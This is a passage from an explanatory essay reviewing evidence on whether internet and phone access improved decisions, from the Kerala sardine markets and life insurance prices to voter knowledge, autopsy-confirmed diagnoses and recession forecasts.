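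The setting may also have mattered. Students in Malawi had to use the devices alone, in a supervised room with fixed hours, and for only about half an hour if others were waiting. It is easier to spend a short session in a quiet room reading than to do so for a whole evening at home, even if no websites are blocked.

The students also had few alternatives, since they had no phones and schools in poor countries are often short of books. The same library might go unused in a school where students had phones and good books. But simply supplying books has often failed to improve results in such schools, as Derksen and colleagues note, so a shortage of reading matter can't be the whole explanation. Wikipedia also let each student choose a topic and a level of difficulty, and one version is written in deliberately simple English.

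The two trials differed in all three respects at once, and in the children they studied, so they cannot separate these explanations. A direct test would need a third group in the same Malawian schools, with the same rooms and hours but full internet access. If that group also improved, the restriction would matter less than it seems. For now, the restriction is the most plausible explanation, because it prevented the uses that were most common in Peru.

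Either way, the gain in Malawi depended on someone restricting students to Wikipedia, a limit that internet customers rarely ask for. Most of the students preferred Wikipedia to their textbooks and teachers for Biology. More than two-thirds thought its information was easier to use and more trustworthy than information on the wider internet, although they had by then spent a year without access to the rest of it.

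### Leaving social media

Most people in rich countries have had internet access for years, so researchers there can learn more by taking part of it away than by providing it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for a time in 2018, and ran a similar trial with Facebook and Instagram in 2020. In such trials, researchers can compare people who leave with people who stay on how much they know about the news, whether they believe false stories, and how *polarised* they are, meaning how far apart supporters of rival parties are in their opinions or how much they dislike each other.

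These measures can move in opposite directions, so combining them into one score for "better informed" would hide important differences. For example, someone might see ten true political stories and two false ones on Facebook each week, many of them about the other party's bad behaviour. If she leaves Facebook and instead hears four true stories a week on the radio and no false ones, she will know less about the news, believe fewer false things and may feel less hostile to her neighbours. Whether she will vote more wisely depends on what was in the six true stories she missed, and on whether her hostility had been affecting her vote.

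The effect of leaving a service also depends on what people do instead. If someone reads a newspaper instead of using Facebook, the trial compares Facebook with a newspaper rather than with, say, sleep. The people most attached to a service may also refuse to leave for any sum that researchers can afford, in which case the results apply best to people who are less attached to it.

Other researchers have left people on social media and changed what appears in their feeds. Some did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, and Piccardi and colleagues published another feed experiment in *Science* in 2025. These experiments can show whether one way of choosing posts makes people more polarised than another, but not whether people would be better off without a feed, since every participant still has one.

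Changing one person's feed also doesn't change what other people post. Suppose a ranking system rewards angry posts, and politicians and journalists learn to write more of them. A participant switched to a calmer ranking still gets a feed drawn from posts written to suit the old one. The experiment may then find a small effect even if the old ranking has done great harm or switching everyone would do great good.

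### Wikipedia articles and Irish judges

A trial in Ireland came closer to measuring decisions than trials that used school exams or news quizzes, which measure knowledge. Researchers added Wikipedia articles about legal cases and found that the articles changed which cases judges cited and how the judges reasoned.

This is striking because judges are trained to find and weigh sources, and their decisions affect other people's lives. It also shows that a free, general-purpose website can influence professionals' work without anyone telling them to use it. Access alone had done very little in Beijing, but judges already need information because they have a question to answer and must give reasons in public.

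A change in citations can show that Wikipedia influenced judges, but not whether it improved their decisions. A judge who finds a relevant case through Wikipedia that they would otherwise have missed may decide better. But a judge may also cite a case because it has a clear article, when another case without one fits the dispute more closely. An article with a subtle mistake could also mislead several judges in the same way, like the shared sources in the Condorcet example. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need an independent standard, such as assessments of the judgments by experts who don't know which cases had articles.

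### From individuals to a society

Field trials change internet access for a limited number of people and compare them with people whose access stays the same, so they can't measure what happens when a whole society gets the technology. If every school in Malawi had a digital library, teachers might change their lessons to use it. Derksen and colleagues gave access to only a fifth of the students, partly to prevent this. Trials are also short. The Beijing students had access for 18 months and the Malawian students for less than a year, but firms and schools may need many years to reorganise around a new tool.

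Chen and Yang tried to estimate part of the wider effect from what roommates told each other. When a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, the student's roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The researchers put this figure into a simple model of how information spreads among students. In this model, giving many more students free access would not spread sensitive news through the whole population, because too few would read it and they would pass too little on. If every student received both access and encouragement, enough would read it for the news to reach everyone.

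The model holds everything else constant. In practice, a government that saw millions of students reading banned newspapers would probably block the tools, and students might talk more freely once they knew others had read the same stories. The roommate figure also leaves out what students told friends who lived elsewhere.

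## What happened where phones, broadband and online services arrived

Researchers who study roll-outs can directly observe the wider effects that Chen and Yang had to estimate with a model. New networks take years to build, so researchers can compare districts that already have mobile phones or broadband with districts that don't yet. The comparison includes effects on everyone in the connected districts, even people who never buy a phone or broadband.

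### How a roll-out study works

Suppose shops in Northtown throw away 10 per cent of their bread and shops in Southtown throw away 8 per cent. Broadband then reaches Northtown but not Southtown, and a year later the figures are 6 and 7 per cent. Waste fell by 4 percentage points in Northtown and by 1 point in Southtown, so the researchers credit broadband with a fall of 3 points. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. It still works if Northtown is bigger, richer or more wasteful than Southtown, because it compares only the changes in waste.

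The researchers have to assume that waste in the two towns would have changed by the same amount without broadband. Companies usually build first where they expect the most customers. The assumption can still hold if they chose Northtown for its size, but if they chose it because a new factory was making it richer, the factory rather than broadband may have reduced the waste. Researchers can check whether waste was already changing at different rates in the two towns before broadband arrived, though they may still miss something else that changed at the same time as broadband arrived. They also have to assume that broadband in Northtown did not affect Southtown, which would be wrong if Northtown's bakers started selling their spare loaves there.

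Simply comparing internet subscribers with everyone else would be misleading because income and education affect both internet use and health care, according to a VoxEU column on childbirth in England.

Roll-out studies often can't show who used the technology or what for. They also mostly capture the first few years, because the comparison ends when the last town is connected.

### Mobile phones and the price of sardines

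The best-known study of this kind took place in the southern Indian state of Kerala, where most adults eat fish every day. Before mobile phones, fishermen at sea could not find out the prices at different beach markets. They had time to visit only one market a day and nobody could afford to store the fish, so they nearly always sold at the nearest one. A good catch off one village could leave it with more sardines than buyers wanted while a village a few miles away ran short.

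In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) describes one such morning in January 1997. Eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea. At two beaches within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave with nothing, although the price there was almost 10 rupees a kilogram. An average boat missed out on up to 3,400 rupees (about $94) in profit by landing at Badagara.

Mobile phone companies connected the coast in three stages, starting with the region around the largest city. Their towers were close enough to shore for phones to work 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. Each unit had one or more boats, and the units came from 15 beach markets, five in each region. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest price within each region, in rupees per kilogram.

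| Phones reached the region in | Before any phones | After the first region got phones | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| July 1998 | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| May 2000 | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

When the first region got phones, its price gap fell by 5.74 rupees, while the gap in the second region fell by 0.89. The difference is 4.85 rupees, close to Jensen's estimate of 4.8. The same sudden fall happened in each of the other regions, but only when that region got phones.

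Between 60 and 75 per cent of boats in each region soon had a phone. Fishermen called buyers on several beaches and agreed a price before they landed. Nobody in the survey had sold outside their local area before, but about a third now did on any given day. Before phones, prices in more than half of the pairs of markets within a region differed by more than the cost of sailing between them. This share fell to between 3 and 8 per cent. The share of fishermen who failed to sell their catch on an average day fell from between 5 and 8 per cent to zero.

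Economic growth is unlikely to explain both the phones and the better markets, because it would have had to improve each region's markets abruptly, just as phones arrived there, at three different times. Jensen also found that fishermen were not catching more fish or less variable amounts. He could not directly test whether phones had changed secret price-fixing or the premiums that nervous buyers paid to secure supplies. But he could predict most of the fall in the price gap from how buyers had responded to the quantity of fish before phones and where boats landed afterwards, so the boats' new routes were probably the main cause.

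Fishermen's profits rose by 8 or 9 per cent on average. Boats with phones earned 184 rupees a day more than before, and boats without them earned 97 rupees more, because phone owners now took their surplus elsewhere and the others faced less competition for local buyers. A trial that gave phones to a few boats and compared them with their neighbours would have missed most of this second gain, or even subtracted it from the estimated benefit of phones.

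Consumers paid about 4 per cent less for sardines. Jensen also estimated that *consumer surplus*, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, rose by 6 per cent. This gain was only 0.14 rupees per person per day, or about 4 rupees a month, which was 0.6 per cent of the average person's total spending.

This is strong evidence that cheap communication can improve a market's collective decisions, in this case about where to send each boatload of fish, but weaker evidence that anyone's judgment improved. A fisherman who sailed home in 1996 chose sensibly given what he could know. Phones gave him better facts and a simple comparison to make.

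### What the fishermen needed besides a phone

For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), Srinivasan and Burrell returned to the region in 2012 and interviewed 80 people in the fishing industry. They found no reason to reject Jensen's main result. People told them phones had helped fishermen choose where to land. But phones helped partly because many fishermen were already free to sell where they liked.

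This freedom was fairly new. In the past, middlemen lent fishermen money for boats and then bought the catch at whatever price they chose. From the 1980s, fishermen's co-operatives offered other loans and hired auctioneers to get a better price. By 2012, an investor who financed a boat usually gained the right to auction its catch and take a commission. Owners of large boats borrowed from investors on several beaches so they would have a trusted auctioneer wherever they landed.

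Small boats used price information less. A difference of 1 rupee per kilogram is worth 5,000 rupees to a boat carrying 5 tonnes, but only 450 rupees to one carrying 450 kilograms, which may not cover the fuel. One small-boat owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in a year, each time because he had been fishing there. Srinivasan and Burrell also found lenders who required borrowers to sell to them and buyers who worked together to keep prices down. The fishermen in Jensen's survey had reported no such restrictions.

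For the *Kerala project*, Steyn and a colleague did fieldwork in 2013 and 2014 to investigate whether fishermen used phones at sea to find the best price, and concluded that their findings did not support the claim. By the time of the fieldwork, better roads had begun to let wholesalers move fish by land, as Jensen noted, which gave boats less reason to change course, so the fieldwork can't settle what happened in 1997. But together with the interviews, it is a good reason not to expect the same results everywhere. A potato farmer who learns the city price gains little if the traders in his village have agreed not to compete and he can't afford to take his crop to the city. Jensen also expected the largest gains in goods that spoil quickly.

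### Soybeans and life insurance

Information seems to have helped soybean farmers too, even though their crop doesn't spoil overnight. Goyal (2010), in *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, studied internet kiosks that showed farmers wholesale prices. A private company began to set them up in Madhya Pradesh in October 2000. After the kiosks arrived, the price of soybeans rose significantly and farmers planted more soybeans.

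However, the company also opened warehouses where farmers could sell to it directly. Knowing the wholesale price might help a farmer bargain with a trader, but so would having another buyer, and the company introduced both together. It had a commercial reason to invest in the warehouses because it was changing how it bought its own supplies. Some of the farmers' gain may also be a loss to traders who used to buy at lower prices, so the rise in farmers' prices doesn't measure the gain to society as a whole.

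In rich countries, websites made it easier to compare the prices of many consumer products. *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2002) studied life insurance in the United States, where comparison sites mostly started in 1996. Customers entered their age, medical details and the amount of cover they wanted, and received dozens of quotes within seconds. They usually still had to buy the policy offline.

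The insurance records did not show who had used these sites, so Brown and Goolsbee used a survey of almost 100,000 people to estimate how fast internet use had grown in groups defined by age, state, occupation and income. They then matched these groups to policies sold from 1992 to 1997. Prices fell faster for groups that went online faster. Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the internet had reduced the price of *term life insurance*, which covers a fixed number of years, by 8 to 15 per cent. They put the gain to consumers at $115 million to $215 million a year or more.

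Two checks make a coincidence less likely. Internet use had grown quickly in some groups before 1996, but it did not lower their prices until the comparison sites existed. The sites did not cover *whole life insurance*, which includes savings and is harder to compare, and its prices did not fall with internet use. If the groups that took up the internet quickly had just been getting healthier or better at bargaining, their whole life policies would probably have become cheaper too.

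The sites could have affected prices this much even though only about 5 per cent of internet users had ever researched life insurance online by 1999. Few people are looking for life insurance at any one time, so the share of buyers who researched it online may have been much higher. An insurer that loses customers to cheaper rivals may also cut its price for everyone, including those who never compare.

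The spread of prices within groups first widened, then narrowed, as more people went online. If only a few customers compare prices, some insurers compete for them while others keep charging everyone else high prices. In Brown and Goolsbee's simulation, the spread grew until about a tenth of customers could compare prices for free, then shrank. A study that ended before the spread narrowed might have suggested that the internet had made the market work worse.

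### Investors who went online

People who bought shares in the 1990s also gained faster access to prices, news and one another's opinions. Barber and Odean (2002), in *Online Investors*, followed 1,607 people who switched from phone to online trading. Before the switch, they beat the stock market by more than 2 per cent a year. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed the market by more than 3 per cent a year.

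The Motley Fool's *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*, a press account of an early version of the research, reports that before going online, these investors replaced shares worth 70 per cent of their portfolio each year, compared with 50 per cent in a control group. Their annual rate jumped to 120 per cent in the first month online and then settled at 96 per cent. Most traded more, but a very active tenth of the group drove the initial surge.

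These figures can't show that going online caused all of the losses. The investors chose when to switch, and people are more likely to take up trading with enthusiasm after a few good years. Some of their earlier success was probably luck, which would not have lasted even if they had kept trading by phone. Suppose investors normally trail the market by 1 per cent because of trading costs, but those who go online are the ones who happen to have beaten it by 2 per cent. Their average result relative to the market would be expected to fall by 3 percentage points even if going online had no effect. Investors might also have gone online because they already planned to trade more.

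A roll-out study would largely avoid this problem by comparing regions that got online trading at different times. Without one, we can link the new service to the increase in trading more confidently than to the fall in returns, because trading rose so sharply in the first month. Barber and Odean found that lower costs, faster trades and easier access did not explain the results, and argued that overconfidence could. Investors who had done well gave themselves too much credit, and plentiful information and control over their own trades made them feel more capable than they were. People who used what-if analysis or searched the web for explanations had a similar illusion, but the investors lost their own money because of it.

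### Childbirth in England and hospitals in the United States

Health decisions are different because a patient may lack both the expertise to judge a treatment and any chance to try the alternative. *Mums Go Online* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) studied births in England between 2000 and 2011. It compared neighbouring areas where mothers were likely to be similar but the quality of internet access differed sharply for technical reasons.

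Mothers in areas with better access were 2.5 per cent more likely to have a caesarean section, and first-time mothers were 6 per cent more likely. If 200 of every 1,000 mothers would otherwise have had one, these increases would add 5 and 12 caesareans per 1,000 births respectively. An earlier version of the paper by Amaral-Garcia and colleagues found that the effect was largest among mothers with low incomes and little education, whose caesarean rate gradually caught up with that of richer and better-educated mothers.

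Another version of *Mums Go Online* reports that the extra operations raised costs but did not change the health of mothers or babies. Judged by health and cost alone, the decisions got slightly worse. But a woman who fears a long labour may reasonably prefer a caesarean even if it does not make her healthier, and poorer mothers may not have known before that they could ask for one. Patients in England usually don't pay for the operation, so a choice can serve a woman's aims and still be a poor use of public money. The study shows that information changed whose requests were met, or perhaps what mothers requested, but it does not show how satisfied they were.

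The results in the United States were more encouraging. In *Broadband Internet Access and Health Outcomes*, Van Parys and Brown studied common procedures under Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, as broadband spread between 1999 and 2008. They estimated that broadband improved patients' health outcomes by 5 per cent, mainly because patients chose better hospitals and doctors. They also found some evidence that the hospitals and doctors themselves improved.

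The gain was larger for colonoscopies than for heart attacks and strokes. According to ITIF's *Broadband Adoption Explains 12 Percent of Reduction in Medicare Patients Mortality* (2023), a summary by an American technology think tank, hospital visits for colonoscopy complications were 6.4 per cent less common in postal areas with at least four broadband companies than in those with none. For heart attacks and strokes, the rate of death or readmission within 30 days was only 1 per cent lower. This fits the explanation that patients were choosing better, since they have weeks to compare hospitals before a colonoscopy but no time to do so during a heart attack.

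The English mothers were choosing a procedure whose value depends partly on the mother's own preferences, while the American patients could look for a hospital where fewer patients had died or been readmitted. The second choice is much easier to get right with a search engine, if someone has collected the figures.

### Voting and trust in government

Falck, Gold and Heblich used the spread of broadband to study political participation in Germany, as did Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti in Britain and Campante, Durante and Sobbrio in Italy. Participation is easy to count, but it is a poor proxy for judgment. Broadband might raise turnout by helping people learn about candidates, or lower it by drawing them away from local news to entertainment.

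A fall in turnout could even make an election more accurate. Suppose that 300 of a town's 1,000 voters follow local politics and choose the better candidate 70 per cent of the time, while the other 700 do no better than chance. If everyone votes, the better candidate can expect 56 per cent of the vote. If 400 of the uninformed voters stay at home and watch films, the expected share rises to 60 per cent. But the council would then have less reason to mend the roads in neighbourhoods where people had stopped voting, so its later decisions might get worse.

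The internet also changes which parties exist. Italy's Five Star Movement grew out of the comedian Beppe Grillo's blog and became one of the country's largest parties within a few years. A trial that connected a few hundred households could not have produced this effect, and a roll-out study that ended too soon would not have measured it.

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya studied how 3G, the generation of mobile networks that made browsing the web on a phone practical, affected perceptions of corruption and votes for populist parties. These parties typically claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite, so they stand to gain if more people come to think the elite is corrupt.

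A fall in trust can reflect better judgment rather than damage. Suppose officials take bribes routinely in one country and almost never in another, and 60 per cent of people in each trust their government. If mobile internet reduces trust to 40 per cent in the corrupt country and leaves it at 60 in the honest one, people have become better at judging their governments. If trust falls to 40 per cent in both, they have only become more suspicious. Average trust falls in either case, so to tell the two apart researchers need a measure of corruption that doesn't depend on public opinion.

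The Beijing students' loss of trust was probably a better-informed judgment, since it followed news of real events, though their gloomy economic forecasts suggest they may have become too distrustful. People who lose trust in a corrupt government judge it more accurately, but they won't necessarily elect a better one, because the opposition may be even more corrupt.

### Whether broadband divided people

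Researchers disagree about polarisation in the United States partly because they have made different comparisons. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar compared places with more and less access to broadband, while Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared groups that use the internet a lot with groups that use it little, such as the elderly.

Both approaches can be sound and still leave different impressions. If hostility between supporters of rival parties rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale over two decades, both among people who are always online and among people who never are, the internet would look like a poor explanation for the national trend. But a county that got broadband early might still be 2 points more hostile than a similar county that got it late. Broadband would then have made polarisation worse without being its main cause.

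Comparing heavy internet users with people who never go online may also understate the internet's influence, because it can affect both groups. Someone who is never online may still watch a television presenter who gets stories from social media, or vote for a politician who has learned to attract attention there. Comparing whole places captures more of this indirect influence, but not the part that spreads through national television to every county at once.

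The mixed results in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues can't settle the dispute, because most of the associations they collected could reflect the kind of people who use the internet rather than its effects. A few good studies of internet roll-outs may therefore be more useful than many surveys.

Radio and television also reached some places before others, and economists have studied them with the same method. Strömberg (2004) examined the effect of radio on public spending in the United States, and Gentzkow (2006) the effect of television on turnout. Spending is an especially useful outcome because it is an actual government decision. Even before the internet, politicians had more reason to help people who would hear about it on the radio, which could bring money to places that newspapers had neglected or take it from poorer places with fewer radios. Competition for attention also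 predates the internet, and it is easier to see with television, since someone who spends the evening watching a comedy is not reading the newspaper.

### Testing the prediction about feedback

The theories predicted that easier access to information would improve decisions where people get quick feedback and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Kerala's fishermen fit this prediction very well. Life insurance fits if customers are deciding how much to pay, because they can see at once which quote is lower. It would fit less well if they were deciding which company will still be around to pay a claim in thirty years.

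The online investors are an exception. They could see the value of their shares every minute and bore their own losses, yet they did worse, probably because share prices give quick but very poor feedback. Suppose an investor's habits cost him 3 per cent a year on average, while luck typically moves his result by about 20 percentage points in either direction. He still has a 44 per cent chance of beating the market in any one year. After ten years, he has nearly a one-in-three chance of being ahead of the market overall, and if he is, he may reasonably feel that his method works. By contrast, a fisherman quoted 4 rupees on one beach and 9 on another can tell immediately which price is better.

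The Medicare patients are an exception in the other direction. Most people have a given operation only once or twice, so they learn little from their own mistakes, but these patients still seem to have chosen better hospitals. They could use records of the results for thousands of other patients. People can learn from others' experience if someone collects the results and publishes them in a form that people can compare.

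The prediction therefore needs a small change. People who bear the consequences of their mistakes have a reason to look carefully, but the information they see must also show which choice is better. Prices for the same fish or insurance policy do this almost automatically, and hospital records can do it once somebody has gathered them. Daily share price movements don't, and neither does most political news. Competition in the fish and insurance markets also passed some of the benefit on to people who had not looked anything up. Elections have no similar way to protect people from the choices of voters who did not look.

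## Long-run records of public knowledge and professional decisions

Roll-out studies usually cover only the few years before a network reaches the last district. To find out whether voters, doctors and economists make fewer mistakes than they did decades ago, researchers need results from the same test, repeated over that period. Such records cover everyone, including people who never used the new technology, and span enough time for firms and schools to reorganise around it.

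Long-run records can show whether decisions got better, but not why. Suppose a ferry company's boats arrived late on 10 per cent of trips in 1990 and still do. Its captains may have learned nothing, or the harbour may now have twice as many ships, and the captains may have needed much more skill, or satellite navigation, to keep the figure at 10 per cent. A fall to 5 per cent would be just as hard to interpret if the company had dropped its most difficult route. A flat record therefore doesn't prove that a technology was useless, though it does count against the claim that wider access made decisions obviously better.

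### What Americans knew in 1989 and 2007

Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know* (2007) tested 1,502 adults on their knowledge of public affairs by phone in February 2007. Nine of the questions were the same as, or similar to, questions asked in about 1989. The table gives the percentage of people who answered each one correctly.

| Question | Earlier survey | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
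| Name the vice president | 74 | 69 | −5 |
| Name their state's governor | 74 | 66 | −8 |
| Name the president of Russia (first asked in 1994) | 47 | 36 | −11 |
| Know that America has a trade deficit | 81 | 68 | −13 |
| Know which party controls the House of Representatives | 68 | 76 | +8 |
| Know that the chief justice is a conservative | 30 | 37 | +7 |
| Identify the Speaker of the House (Foley, then Pelosi) | 14 | 49 | +35 |
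| Identify the defence secretary (Cheney, then Gates) | 13 | 21 | +8 |
| Identify a former White House aide on trial (Poindexter in 1990, then Libby) | 60 | 29 | −31 |

Five scores fell and four rose, and the average fell from 51 to 50 per cent. The largest changes probably reflect differences in the news more than changes in the public. Nancy Pelosi had just become the first female Speaker, while Lewis Libby's trial got much less coverage than the Iran-Contra scandal, which involved John Poindexter. Trade disputes with Japan were often in the news in the late 1980s, which may be why more people knew about the trade deficit then.

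Rising education should have raised the scores, since the share of adults with a college degree grew from 17 to 27 per cent between 1989 and 2007, and the share with a high school education or less fell from 60 to 50 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions* compares people with similar education on the five questions asked identically in both years. The share who got at least four right fell from 80 to 74 per cent among college graduates, from 59 to 51 per cent among people with some college education, and from 41 to 30 per cent among those with no more than a high school education.

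Weighted by the size of each group, these figures suggest that the share of all adults with at least four right answers fell from about 52 to 47 per cent. If education had stayed at its 1989 level and each group had scored as it did in 2007, the share would have fallen to about 42 per cent. Rising education therefore appears to have hidden about half of a 10-point decline.

But the decline within each group may partly be an illusion. If ten people score 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 0 on a quiz, and only the top two went to college, graduates average 85 and the others average 35. If the person who scores 70 also goes to college and learns nothing about politics there, the averages fall to 80 and 30, although nobody knows any less. Something similar probably happened as more Americans went to college. The true decline may therefore have been closer to 5 points than to 10, and chance could account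 for much of that, since Pew Research Center put the 2007 survey's margin of error at 3 points.

Public knowledge seems to have been stable for much longer. In *The Good-Citizen Quiz* (*Columbia Journalism Review*), Michael Schudson and Tony Dokoupil note that Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found about the same level of political knowledge in the 1980s and early 1990s as in the 1940s. Television, cable news and the early web all arrived during that period, and many more people finished school. Schudson and Dokoupil also doubt that naming officials is a good test of citizenship.

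People's answers also depend on how the interviewer asks the question. Only 36 per cent could name Vladimir Putin unprompted, but 60 per cent picked him from a list in a separate survey. Anyone with an internet connection has something like that list, so a memory test may miss part of what people gained from the web. It does measure what they know when they hear a politician speak and don't stop to check.

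The comparison also ends in 2007, when only 37 per cent of Americans regularly got news from one of the main types of news website, and few owned a smartphone or followed politics on social media. Pew's results are therefore evidence about cable television and the early web, and can't show what happened to public knowledge after smartphones became common.

### More choice and a wider gap

Average political knowledge can stay the same while some people come to know more and others less. The political scientist Markus Prior (2005) found that more media choice widened the gap in political knowledge between people who like news and people who prefer entertainment.

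When television had only a few channels and they all showed the news at the same time, someone waiting for a comedy might watch the headlines because nothing else was on. Cable television and the internet let that person avoid the news completely and let an enthusiast follow it all day. Suppose half the public are news enthusiasts who score 60 on a quiz, and the other half score 50. If more choice raises the enthusiasts' score to 70 and lowers everyone else's to 40, the average stays at 55 but the gap grows from 10 points to 30.

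Prior's result could help explain the flat average, though Pew's comparison doesn't test this explanation. In Pew's 2007 survey, 69 per cent of the most knowledgeable third of the public enjoyed following the news "a lot", compared with 16 per cent of the least knowledgeable third. Among people who used no news source regularly, 73 per cent were in the bottom third. One survey can't show whether this gap had grown, or how far interest leads to knowledge rather than the other way round.

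A wider knowledge gap does not necessarily make elections worse if the people who lose interest also stop voting, as in the example town, where uninformed voters stayed at home to watch films. The electorate knows more than the public as a whole. In Pew's survey, 90 per cent of the most knowledgeable third were registered to vote, compared with 53 per cent of the least knowledgeable.

### Votes that match a voter's own priorities

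A quiz measures knowledge, which may not affect how people vote. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk proposed a measure called *correct voting*, which comes closer to measuring decision quality. Researchers ask voters which issues they care about and what they want done about them, then check whether each voter chose the candidate who best matches those answers.

Suppose a nurse cares twice as much about hospital funding as about taxes. Candidate A agrees with her about hospitals and B agrees with her about taxes, so A scores 2 and B scores 1. By this measure, the correct vote is for A. A union leaflet or a party label may be enough for her to vote correctly, even if she doesn't know the Speaker's name.

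The method avoids imposing the researcher's politics on the voter, but it takes the voter's priorities as given. If a false story online has convinced her that the hospital is about to close, her vote may count as correct even though it rests on a mistake. The measure also depends on how much the candidates differ. When they disagree about almost everything, voters can easily tell which is closer to them, so correct voting might rise only because the parties had moved apart. To credit the internet with an improvement, researchers would have to compare elections in which the choice was about equally difficult.

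### Diagnoses checked after death

Doctors' decisions have a firmer standard, because a pathologist can often establish what a patient died of and compare it with what the doctors believed. In *Autopsy Revelation*, Shojania (2004) describes a review in which he and his colleagues looked for a trend in autopsy studies from several decades. They combined 53 sets of autopsies and adjusted for differences in country, type of patient and the share of deaths that led to an autopsy.

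Major errors, in which doctors had missed the main disease or the cause of death, became about 19 per cent less common per decade (plausible range 2 to 34 per cent). Errors that had probably affected whether the patient survived became about 33 per cent less common per decade. At those rates, over forty years, 100 major errors would fall to about 42, and 100 of the more serious errors would fall to about 20.

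The adjustment for the number of autopsies is important because hospitals now do far fewer of them. In the United States, the share of non-forensic deaths followed by an autopsy fell from between 40 and 50 per cent to under 6 per cent in about a generation. If doctors missed the cause of ten deaths in every 100, autopsies on all 100 would find a 10 per cent error rate. But if doctors sent only the 20 most puzzling cases for autopsy, and these included six of the ten errors, the rate would appear to be 30 per cent.

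Shojania argues that this effect is modest, because doctors are bad at guessing which autopsies will surprise them. Even so, the review estimated that an American hospital at the time would find major errors in about 8 per cent of cases if it autopsied everyone who died, and in about 24 per cent if it autopsied only one in twenty. If a hospital's autopsy rate fell, it could therefore record no improvement even though its doctors were improving.

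This may explain some of the disagreement between studies. According to Shojania, those that followed a single hospital for decades generally found no change, although at one of the hospitals major errors halved between 1972 and 1992, probably because of better clinical skills and new procedures. More recent results also differ:

- Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues (2012), in *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, examined 1,800 randomly chosen autopsies in Berlin. Cases in which doctors missed a fatal condition that they might have been able to treat fell from 25.8 per cent in 1988 to 10.7 per cent in 2008.
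- *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* found discrepancies of any kind, major or minor, in 23.1 per cent of autopsies on intensive-care patients at one hospital, compared with 22.5 and 21 per cent in two earlier studies there.
- *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* found no significant fall in major errors among 289 autopsies over 14 years.

In the Berlin study, two-thirds of the patients examined in 2008 had been in intensive care, up from a quarter in 1988. Doctors test and monitor such patients closely, so the change might have made diagnosis look better than it was. But serious errors fell significantly both in intensive care and on other wards. Minor discrepancies rose from 16 to 33 per cent, perhaps because pathologists recorded them more carefully once they had fewer major errors to report. Falling autopsy rates are unlikely to explain the lack of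 change in the second study, because that hospital had been doing more autopsies.

Doctors probably miss fewer fatal diseases than they did in the 1960s, but they still miss many. In 26 per cent of 1,112 autopsies at a large Berlin hospital between 2010 and 2013, the cause of death differed from the doctors' diagnosis (Kurz, Sido and colleagues, 2021, *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy*).

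The fall began well before doctors had personal computers or the web, so much of it must have another cause. Ultrasound, for example, let doctors see inside a patient without surgery. The autopsy records can't show whether looking up journal articles online later contributed to the fall.

### Recessions

Economists who forecast growth have been better placed than most people to benefit from cheap computing and data, because they make the same kind of prediction every year, in public, and soon learn whether it was right.

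An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with results in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 recessions, or 12 per cent of cases. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted a recession in only five of the 153. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund were almost identical.

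False alarms were rare. In April of the previous year, private forecasters predicted only 13 recessions, eight of which did not happen. In 1,150 of 1,306 cases, they correctly predicted whether output would fall. Predicting growth in every case would have been correct 1,153 times.

The forecasts still have some value, since their main purpose is to predict how fast an economy will grow. Forecasters also had some idea that trouble was coming, and cut their predictions as a recession year approached, but by much too little. An and colleagues split the recessions into two groups, those before the Great Recession (the worldwide slump that followed the financial crisis of 2008) and a later group. The table shows how many recessions forecasters missed in each.

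| When they made the forecast | Missed in the earlier period (of 70) | Missed in the later period (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 70 (100%) | 78 (94%) |
| October of the year before | 69 (99%) | 73 (88%) |
| April of the recession year | 45 (64%) | 24 (29%) |
| October of the recession year | 20 (29%) | 15 (18%) |

Forecasters got better at recognising a recession that had already begun, but they hardly improved at predicting one a year ahead. The first improvement may be partly luck, because the later group of recessions almost certainly includes the many in 2009, and by April of that year the world economy was plainly in trouble.

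An and colleagues consider several explanations. Economic data arrive late, models may handle unusual years badly, and some recessions follow events that nobody can predict. Forecasters may also prefer being wrong with everyone else to risking being wrong alone. However, they also missed strong booms. Even in December of a boom year, their growth estimates were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This suggests that they lacked the right information or models, though people may also be slow to accept news of anything unusual.

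Predicting recessions more readily would not solve the problem. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of an American recession within a year at 100 per cent, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). Many other forecasters expected one because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply to reduce inflation, and similar rises had led to a recession decades earlier. But the economy grew in 2023 and unemployment stayed low. Axios suggests that economic predictions mostly reflect present conditions, and in late 2022 inflation was high and share prices had been falling. That would also explain why forecasters stay optimistic just before a recession.

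### When forecasting gets easier

Forecasts of ordinary growth also need an adjustment for difficulty. Suppose that in one decade growth typically differs from its average by 3 percentage points, and forecasters miss it by 1.5. In the next decade it differs by only 1 point, and they miss it by 0.8. Their errors have almost halved, but predicting average growth every year would have produced errors twice as large as theirs in the first decade and only 25 percent larger in the second.

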